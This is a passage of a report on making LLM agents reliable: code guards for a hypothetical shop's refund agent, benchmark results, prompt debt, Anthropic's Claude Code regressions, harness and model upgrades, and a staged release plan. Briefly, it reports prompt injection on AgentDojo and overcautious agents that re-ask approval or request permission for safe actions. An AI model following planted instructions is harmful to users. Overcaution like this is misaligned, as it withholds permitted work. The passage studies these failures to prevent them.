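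With the repaired rules in force, the share of database changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The starting figures depend on a strict reading, under which every change needs its own confirmation from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting figures are 36.8% and 13.6%. Of the 40 remaining breaches in retail, 21 involved two clauses that the translation had left out, so the guard couldn't enforce them.

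The effect on successful work varies more. This table gives pass^4 on τ²-Bench without and with each system. ToolGuard is a set of guards in ordinary code that Kang and colleagues tested alongside their own system.

| System | Model running the agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Average of three frontier models | 58% → 67% | 72% → 75% | Not tested | Under 4% in model fees |
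| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 21% → 34% | 25% → 23% | Not tested | No model calls for checks |
| ToolGuard | GPT-5.4 | 46% → 52% | Not tested | Not tested | No model calls for checks |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | 46% → 62% | 60% → 61% | 19% → 61% | About $0.40 per conversation |

Guards can raise an agent's success rate because a forbidden change usually counts as a failure, and blocking the change gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In the airline test, the agent made a third as many changes with NOMOS as without it, but completed more tasks.

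The averages hide some losses. With FORGE, GPT-5.2's airline score rose from 34% to 62%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 76% to 68%. With ToolGuard, the agent correctly handled requests it should refuse in 97% of attempts, up from 87%, but it completed permitted changes in only 21%, down from 43%, a drop that counting only breaches would miss.

The trade-off was worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent encounters instructions planted by an attacker. FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A legitimate task sometimes looks just like an attack. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill, where the account number appears only in the bill. Their guard blocked payments to accounts found that way, which stopped the attacker but also blocked the payment the user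 wanted.

### What formal verification can cover

Formal verification means proving, usually with software, that a program has some property for every possible input. The argument about the $200 guard is a small example done by hand. Because a workflow graph has a limited number of steps, software can follow every path and confirm that none reaches a refund above $200 without passing through approval. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that a tool can extract such a graph from the source code, since the developer fixed it there. An agent that organizes its work by free-form prompting has no such graph, and it may loop, skip a step or act before checking a condition.

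A verified property may guarantee less than its name suggests. NOMOS checks each rule for deadlock separately, so it can miss two rules that block each other. Suppose one of the shop's rules forbids refunds until the agent has sent a return label, and another forbids return labels until the agent has issued the refund. Neither rule causes a deadlock alone, but together they prevent every refund.

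Verification can't show that the model judged the case correctly. The proof holds for every model because it allows any output, so it can't establish whether the kettle arrived damaged. If the agent accepts a false claim and refunds $180, every verified part has worked as intended. The shop can lower the threshold to limit losses or have a person check a sample of claims, but only testing can show how often the agent's judgement is right.

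The proof also doesn't cover the agent's messages. In FORGE's AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final reply, which the system didn't check. The refund agent could promise a customer a $260 refund that the guard then blocks.

### The case against fixed structure

*SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a workflow graph can express only the task structures its designer anticipated. The customer whose parcel went to her late father's address might not get past the first step of the refund workflow, because the account isn't hers. The developer can add a branch for bereavement, then divorce, then closed companies, until the graph is as hard to maintain as the prompt it replaced. Each change also requires a programmer.

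Structure also seems to stop helping as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents that build machine-learning systems. It compared four elaborate open-source harnesses with one long agent session that had a few simple tools, using the same models, hardware and time limit. With frontier models, none of the four harnesses did better than the simple session. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one harness did better on average, which suggests that weaker models still benefit from a prescribed way of working.

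*ReCreate* (2026) argues that designs made by people limit what a model can do. Five harnesses, all running GPT-4o, attempted the same 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147, but at least one of the five solved 184 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five attempts with a single harness would also solve more problems in total than the best single attempt.

Both studies concern structure that prescribes how an agent works, on tasks where the only aim is a good result. Neither tested a rule that forbids a costly action. The $200 guard doesn't restrict how the agent reasons or the order in which it looks things up, so these results are not a reason to remove it.

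The case for fixing the order of every step is weaker. Doing so helped greatly in telecom, where order matters, but negligibly in retail. The gains also shrank in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues once the agent could reason. In the same study, enforcing rules in code raised the larger model's success in airline tasks from 39% to 54% but made no difference for a smaller model that rarely attempted forbidden changes. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognize from free text when something was due, and enforcing a model's judgement about this lowered the smaller agent's score from 63% to 55%. Code should therefore enforce rules that depend on facts, such as the total already paid, and leave judgements to the agent or a person.

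Companies have mostly constrained their agents so far. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 16 of the 20 teams interviewed used predefined workflows, and 68% of the agents in the survey took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The teams gave control and reliability as their reasons, but they were using 2025 models, and a common practice isn't necessarily the best one. Salesforce reports that its earlier agents, which relied on the model for every decision, kept no record of completed steps and sent users back to them. Since February 2026 its product has combined scripted steps with model reasoning. A Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce has a commercial interest in saying so, but the independent measurements also show this problem.

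For the refund agent, the shop could use guards to check the customer's identity, the total refunded and where the money goes, and leave other decisions to the agent. It should also let the agent transfer a customer to a human colleague at any point. When the woman writes about her late father's order, the agent can work out what happened and explain it to the colleague. The guard will block a refund to a new card, and the colleague can decide whether to make an exception.

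## Changing the prompt, the software or the model safely

A guard on the refund agent's payments keeps working when somebody edits the prompt, updates the harness or switches to a newer model. The agent's other behaviour may change each time, and whoever approves the update often has only a text diff to judge it by.

### Why an edit is hard to review

A diff shows which words were added or removed between two versions of a text. In ordinary code, a reviewer can then look up which other parts of the program use the changed function. Mahesh (2026), in *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, a post on Google's developer blog, points out that a system prompt has no boundaries like those between functions, so one added sentence could affect anything the agent does.

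Suppose the shop adds "Keep messages short" to its prompt, and the agent then stops giving a reason when it refuses a refund and no longer asks whether the customer is returning anything else. A comparison of the old and new prompts would show only the three added words, not these changes in behavior.

A model can help people review prompt changes by summarizing them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, uses GPT-5.6 Luna to summarize each change in the version history of Anthropic's published prompts. Willison chose an OpenAI model in case the text of Claude's own prompt influenced Claude's opinion of it. Such summaries are useful for finding new rules in a long prompt, but they can't predict how often the model will follow those rules.

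### How one-line fixes pile up

Adding a sentence to the prompt is usually the fastest way to correct an agent. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts for two successive Claude models and finds several such corrections. The newer prompt tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls this a hot fix, and guesses that Anthropic either couldn't train the habit out of the model or noticed it too late. The newer prompt also adds exceptions, such as rent payments and the name of a person's bank, to a rule about storing financial details, presumably because the shorter version had caused mistakes.

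Some additions to a prompt have nothing to do with the model. For example, the new prompt has a long section against reproducing song lyrics, which Willison noticed within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

Each of these lines may be reasonable, but a year later nobody remembers why a line is there or dares to delete it. Breunig calls the result prompt debt and warns that it can leave a team stuck on older models.

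The shop can avoid some of this by keeping a note with every fix:

The rule "If a customer mentions an earlier approval, ask a manager again" was written for the model in use at the time, after the agent mistook an old note in its memory for approval of a new refund. Case 212 tests the rule, which is due for review when the model next changes.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026 Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that the company had made itself:

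| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first was deliberate. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company reversed the decision. In this case, Anthropic had measured the loss of capability correctly but misjudged how much users would mind it.

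The second was a fault in the harness. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

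This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was to the prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss in performance, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic took the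 instruction out.

That number calls for caution because Anthropic gives neither the size of the test nor the number of other tests that showed nothing, and it blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes". Still, the episode illustrates two problems. The line was meant to make one model less wordy, but it also applied to two older models. It also arrived on the same day as a new model, so a user who got worse results on April 17 would naturally have blamed the new model.

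### Why it looked like general decline

In April a user could have run into any of these faults, or none. The effort setting affected only people who had kept the default, and the bug only those who came back to an old session. The two overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit began six days after the bug fix. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", which was at first hard to tell from the usual variation in complaints. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

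An average over all users would have understated the bug's effect on the sessions it touched. Suppose 5% of sessions were resumed after an hour, and the bug made 20% of those fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. The overall success rate would fall by one percentage point, which is easy to dismiss, while the rate for the resumed sessions would fall by 20 points.

Anthropic promised these controls:

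- A broad set of tests, run separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- Continued ablations to measure what each line does.
- New tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Guidance that limits a change meant for one model to that model.
- A waiting period, more tests and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable.
- More staff using exactly the version that the public has.
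- A better code reviewer. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and all the related code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures address the failures fairly directly. Gradual release is probably the most valuable, because some users get the old version while others get the new one, so a general rise in complaints would show up in both groups. But these are only intentions, and the account comes from the company responsible. It also leaves open the hard problem of catching failures that nobody thought to test for, since the length limit passed every test Anthropic had thought to run beforehand.

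### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Users of coding agents often blame the model when quality drops. To find out how much the harness (the software around the model) contributes, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran every release with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server, so only the harness changed. Each release tried to fix each of 50 real software bugs twice, which made 3,500 runs.

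The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39%, with some of the earliest versions scoring highest. The solve rate showed no significant trend over time (p = 0.231), but token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

The increase has two known causes. The text that the model received at the first step, which contains the system prompt and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Because the harness resends the history at every turn, 18% more turns adds more than 18% to the total input. The two changes still probably don't account for the whole increase.

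The project had more than 300 unit tests and also tested larger parts of the program. Every regression Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined had passed all of these tests. One release rewrote the tools for searching code and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. It solved the same share of tasks as the previous release, but token use rose from 217,000 to 330,000 per task. No automated check measured token use or the share of tasks solved. The researchers suggest that measuring these on every change would cost too much for a project that releases ten versions a week.

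### What 50 tasks can detect

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs between releases to changes in the harness, because the two runs of each task agreed 87.7% of the time. That leaves 12.3% where they disagreed, and it matters more than it seems. A release's score averages 100 runs, and its standard error from run-to-run variation alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.123/2}{100}} \approx 0.025$$

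or 2.5 percentage points. For the difference between two releases it is about 3.5 points, so two equally good releases could easily score up to 7 points apart. The largest gain in the study between one release and the next was 7 points, from 27% to 34%. The paper suggests that a five-line correction to the sampling settings may have helped, but chance is also a good explanation.

The evidence is stronger across all 35 releases. If they had all been equally good, the best and worst would typically have scored about 10 points apart. The actual gap was 16, so some releases probably differed in quality. A large, steady improvement would also have shown up as a trend, but a gain of two or three points over the whole period could have gone unnoticed. A three-point drop in any one release could also have been missed, because detecting it takes hundreds of paired tasks.

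The rise in tokens is much better supported, because it is large and appears in both runs. The paper's figures for single releases are less dependable. It gives the same release a success rate of 27% in one passage and 32.5% in another, and it reports the token increase in the example above as both 139% and 52%, though the token counts support 52%. The study covers only one harness and one model, and other models might perform better with a growing prompt.

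The shop should run the same tests for a harness update as for a change of model. It should also turn off automatic updates and record the cost of each conversation, since cost can rise while the success rate stays the same.

### A prompt fits the model it was written for

A prompt that a team has used for a year contains many instructions added to correct one model's tendencies. When the team changes the model, these instructions stay in the prompt even though some of the tendencies are gone.

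For example, the older of the two Claude prompts that Breunig compared told Claude to make one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one replaces these numbers with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig guesses that the model had followed the numbers too literally. The older prompt also banned bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user asked for them, and gave no reason. Breunig thinks this partly explains why Claude Fable 5 wrote dense paragraphs that read like lists with the bullets taken out. The newer prompt allows lists where they help, and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal chat.

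Anthropic hasn't published the tests behind these edits, so the explanations are only plausible, but its advice to developers is consistent with them. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this model and can make its output worse. Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt by 80% for the same reason.

Some old instructions do more specific damage:

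- Telling Claude Opus 5 to verify its work makes it check too much, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports, because the model already does so without being asked.
- "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6 too brief, since it already writes less than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* also warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can lead the model to request approval for safe, expected actions.
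- Telling Claude Fable 5 to explain its internal reasoning in its reply can set off a safety filter. In a system with a fallback, Anthropic notes, more requests then go to Claude Opus 4.8. A refund agent with the rule "explain your reasoning before each refund" might therefore run partly on a model that the shop had never tested.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to start again with the smallest prompt that does the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. For GPT-5.6, it suggests starting from a prompt that works and removing one group of instructions at a time, running the same tests after each removal. The second approach is safer for a shop whose prompt includes its refund policy, because it tests each deletion separately.

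### What happens when only the model changes

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured two OpenAI model upgrades, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They sent each model the same 900 questions 50 times, with the same prompts and settings. They counted a model as clearly better or worse on a question only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

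| Upgrade | Test | Average change in points | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

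Every upgrade made the model clearly worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. To check whether chance could explain this, Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between the old and new models 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. The shuffled data almost never showed a clear change.

The shares would probably be smaller on easier work, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. They rejected several well-known tests where results hardly varied. Each question also needed only one reply, so the study can't show how small changes add up over a long agent run.

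The 3.9-point drop in the last row of the table shrank to 0.04 when Xu and Wu scored the same replies with a looser version of the checks, which tolerates differences in surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol was still doing nearly everything the instructions asked, but less often in the exact form requested. A person reading the replies might not notice, but a program that expects a certain format would fail.

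Format also caused problems in other tests. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of Claude versions, some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code, and one wrapped its output in extra data. In the same check, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, with the same model. The paper's suspected cause is an unannounced change to the servers, but with only one run each day, the difference could also be due to chance.

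A newer judge model can cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that grade search results. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had got right. If the shop upgrades its agent and its judge together, it can't tell which upgrade changed the score.

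### Does a prompt need rewriting for a new model?

The best evidence from a product in use suggests that a prompt written for one model may not work with another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers about 5.3 million questions a month. Verint tried 11 other models with the existing prompt. It immediately ruled out OpenAI's two open models because they couldn't reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. Most of the remaining models were more accurate than the old one, and the company chose Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

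Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite. They rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice, used Amazon's tool for adapting prompts, and ran an automatic optimizer. None of the new prompts was clearly better. The version from Amazon's tool scored 2.5 points higher on the company's questions, which could be chance, and 3.3 points lower on a public test. They concluded that the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well".

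This is encouraging, but the company's own test had only 51 questions. All the candidates were newer than Claude 3 Haiku, so better models may have made up for a prompt that didn't suit them. And the service answers questions from documents, which involves fewer rules and no payments.

Prompts tuned closely to one model give mixed results on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt to another model improved that model's results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases, worsened them in 16 and made no difference in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), where models judged whether one text followed from another, prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. A team that switches models should therefore try the old prompt first and rewrite only what the tests show to be broken.

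Some developers keep a separate prompt for each model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agents, found that Codex receives a different prompt for each model from OpenAI's server, and that OpenCode has one for each model family. This keeps a fix for one model from affecting another, but it leaves developers with more prompts to maintain.

### Assembling prompts from shared modules

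A company with several agents, or several versions of one prompt, will want to share the common parts. If people copy them by hand, the copies gradually drift apart. Mahesh proposes building a prompt the way programmers build software, from separate files that a program joins before release. For the shop, the source might look like this:

```
include shared/identity_check
include shared/refund_rules       with approval_limit = 200
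if holiday_returns:
    include policies/holiday_returns
```

The build produces the complete text, which people can read, test and compare with the last version. It stops with an error if a file is missing, a value such as `approval_limit` has no definition, or two files include each other. In a simpler system, such a fault might stay hidden until a customer triggered a rarely used section. A further check rebuilds the prompt and compares it with the stored copy, to catch edits made to the finished text but not to the source.

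The guard in the shop's code can also read `approval_limit`, so raising the limit to $250 changes both the prompt and the guard.

These checks concern how the text fits together, so two modules can pass all of them and still contradict each other, or interfere as the unrelated entry did when it shifted the job-rating agent's scores. Five yes-or-no options also produce $2^5 = 32$ possible prompts, and the shop may have tested only two or three of them. Mahesh writes that the stored copy is exactly what runs in production, but this can't cover text that arrives later, such as memories, retrieved documents or the additional modules that Mahesh would have the agent load while it works.

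Mahesh also suggests that agents could write a new module after solving a new kind of problem and submit it for a person to approve. This is safer than letting agents edit their own instructions directly. But agents would also produce one-line fixes faster than people do, so each proposal should come with a test case.

### A release procedure

1. **Give the whole system one version number.** It should cover the prompt, tool descriptions, harness, model, reasoning effort and any fallback model. Going back to last week's prompt doesn't restore last week's agent if the harness has changed too.

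2. **Change one thing at a time.** For a new model, first run the old prompt with the old effort setting. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-5.6, followed by a test at one level lower. Edits to the prompt come afterwards.

3. **Run a fixed set of tests on every model in use.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) would include the main kinds of work and every failure that has already happened, and would rerun the set whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. The set should stay the same during a comparison. Between releases, it should grow.

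4. **Look at groups of related cases.** One changed case may be chance, and the overall average can hide a serious loss. *CASPER* (2026) recommends judging regressions on groups in which the model should do about equally well, such as all refunds on gift cards. There is no reliable shortcut for finding the cases that an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried several, including the new model's confidence in its answers, and none worked for every kind of task.

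5. **Set the limits before looking at the results.** What counts as a regression when an agent's behaviour varies anyway is still an open question, as De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Engineering*, note after a workshop discussion among six participants. The shop has to choose its own definition.

6. **Release to a few customers first.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, while watching errors, delays and users' reactions.

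7. **Keep the old version ready.** Rolling back isn't free, though. Cases that the new version had fixed will break again, and after a good upgrade, going back can break more cases than the upgrade did, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*.

There is little evidence on how well a complete procedure works. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed one application through 38 evaluations over four weeks. The automatic gate approved 36 and rejected two, both at the very start, and no approved version later had to be rolled back. The gate may have worked, or little may have gone wrong after the first two evaluations.

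A structured process seems to save time when moving to a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move, and that such a process cut this to a couple of weeks. The process uses one set of tests to find prompts that break on the new model and another to check that customers' existing work still runs.

### Releasing a new model for the refund agent

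Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the refund agent's model in four months. The developer runs the 800 test tasks on the old model and on its replacement, with the same prompt:

| Group | Tasks | Correct, old model | Correct, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | 300 | 291 | 296 |
| Above $200, no approval yet | 200 | 192 | 197 |
| Software, food and gift cards | 150 | 132 | 141 |
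| Above $200, already approved | 100 | 96 | 81 |
| No rule covers the case | 50 | 41 | 43 |
| **All** | **800** | **752 (94.0%)** | **758 (94.8%)** |

The new model is slightly better overall but fails on 19 of the 100 customers whose refunds a manager has already approved. A developer who looked only at the total would miss this and release the model. In that group, 17 tasks succeeded only with the old model and two only with the new one. The resulting drop of 15 points has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

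The traces show the new model sending these customers back for a second approval, probably because of the rule in the shop's notes, "If a customer mentions an earlier approval, ask a manager again." The old model applied the rule loosely, but the new one applies it to every approval, even one a manager gave ten minutes ago. The rule was meant to stop the agent from relying on old notes, and the guard now does that by checking the approval record.

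The developer deletes the rule only for the new model and runs all 800 tasks again. The approved group rises to 95 correct out of 100, and the group without approval stays at 197 out of 200. Case 212, which led to the rule, passes in all 20 repeats. The guard would have stopped a wrong payment anyway, but an agent that keeps trying to make one would confuse customers.

The shop then plans the gradual release. It has about 1,000 conversations a day, and 12% end in a transfer to a person. If the new version receives 10% of traffic for two days, it will handle about 200 conversations, which is enough to find crashes, unreadable replies or a jump in transfers from 12% to 20%. The shop would learn almost nothing about how it handles large refunds, because there are only 5,000 of those a year and the new version would handle about three in two days.

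So the shop adds a second stage, in which the new version handles half of all new conversations for four weeks. That would be enough to detect a rise in transfers from 12% to about 13%, and would include about 190 large refunds. Both versions run at the same time, so a holiday rush affects them equally. Each customer stays with one version for the whole conversation.

Before starting, the shop writes down that it will go back to the old version if transfers rise by more than three points in the second stage, if the guard refuses twice as many payments per conversation as before, or if any large refund goes out without approval. Such a refund should be impossible, so a single case would mean the guard is faulty and refunds must stop in both versions.

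After a rollback, new conversations go to the old version. A person takes over conversations already in progress, since the old model may be unable to use the new one's stored reasoning. The rollback doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already made, and someone has to check any notes the new version saved to memory.

Once the provider retires the old model, the shop can't go back to it. Testing takes about two weeks and the gradual release another month, and a failed first attempt could double both. The developer should therefore start now, with four months left.
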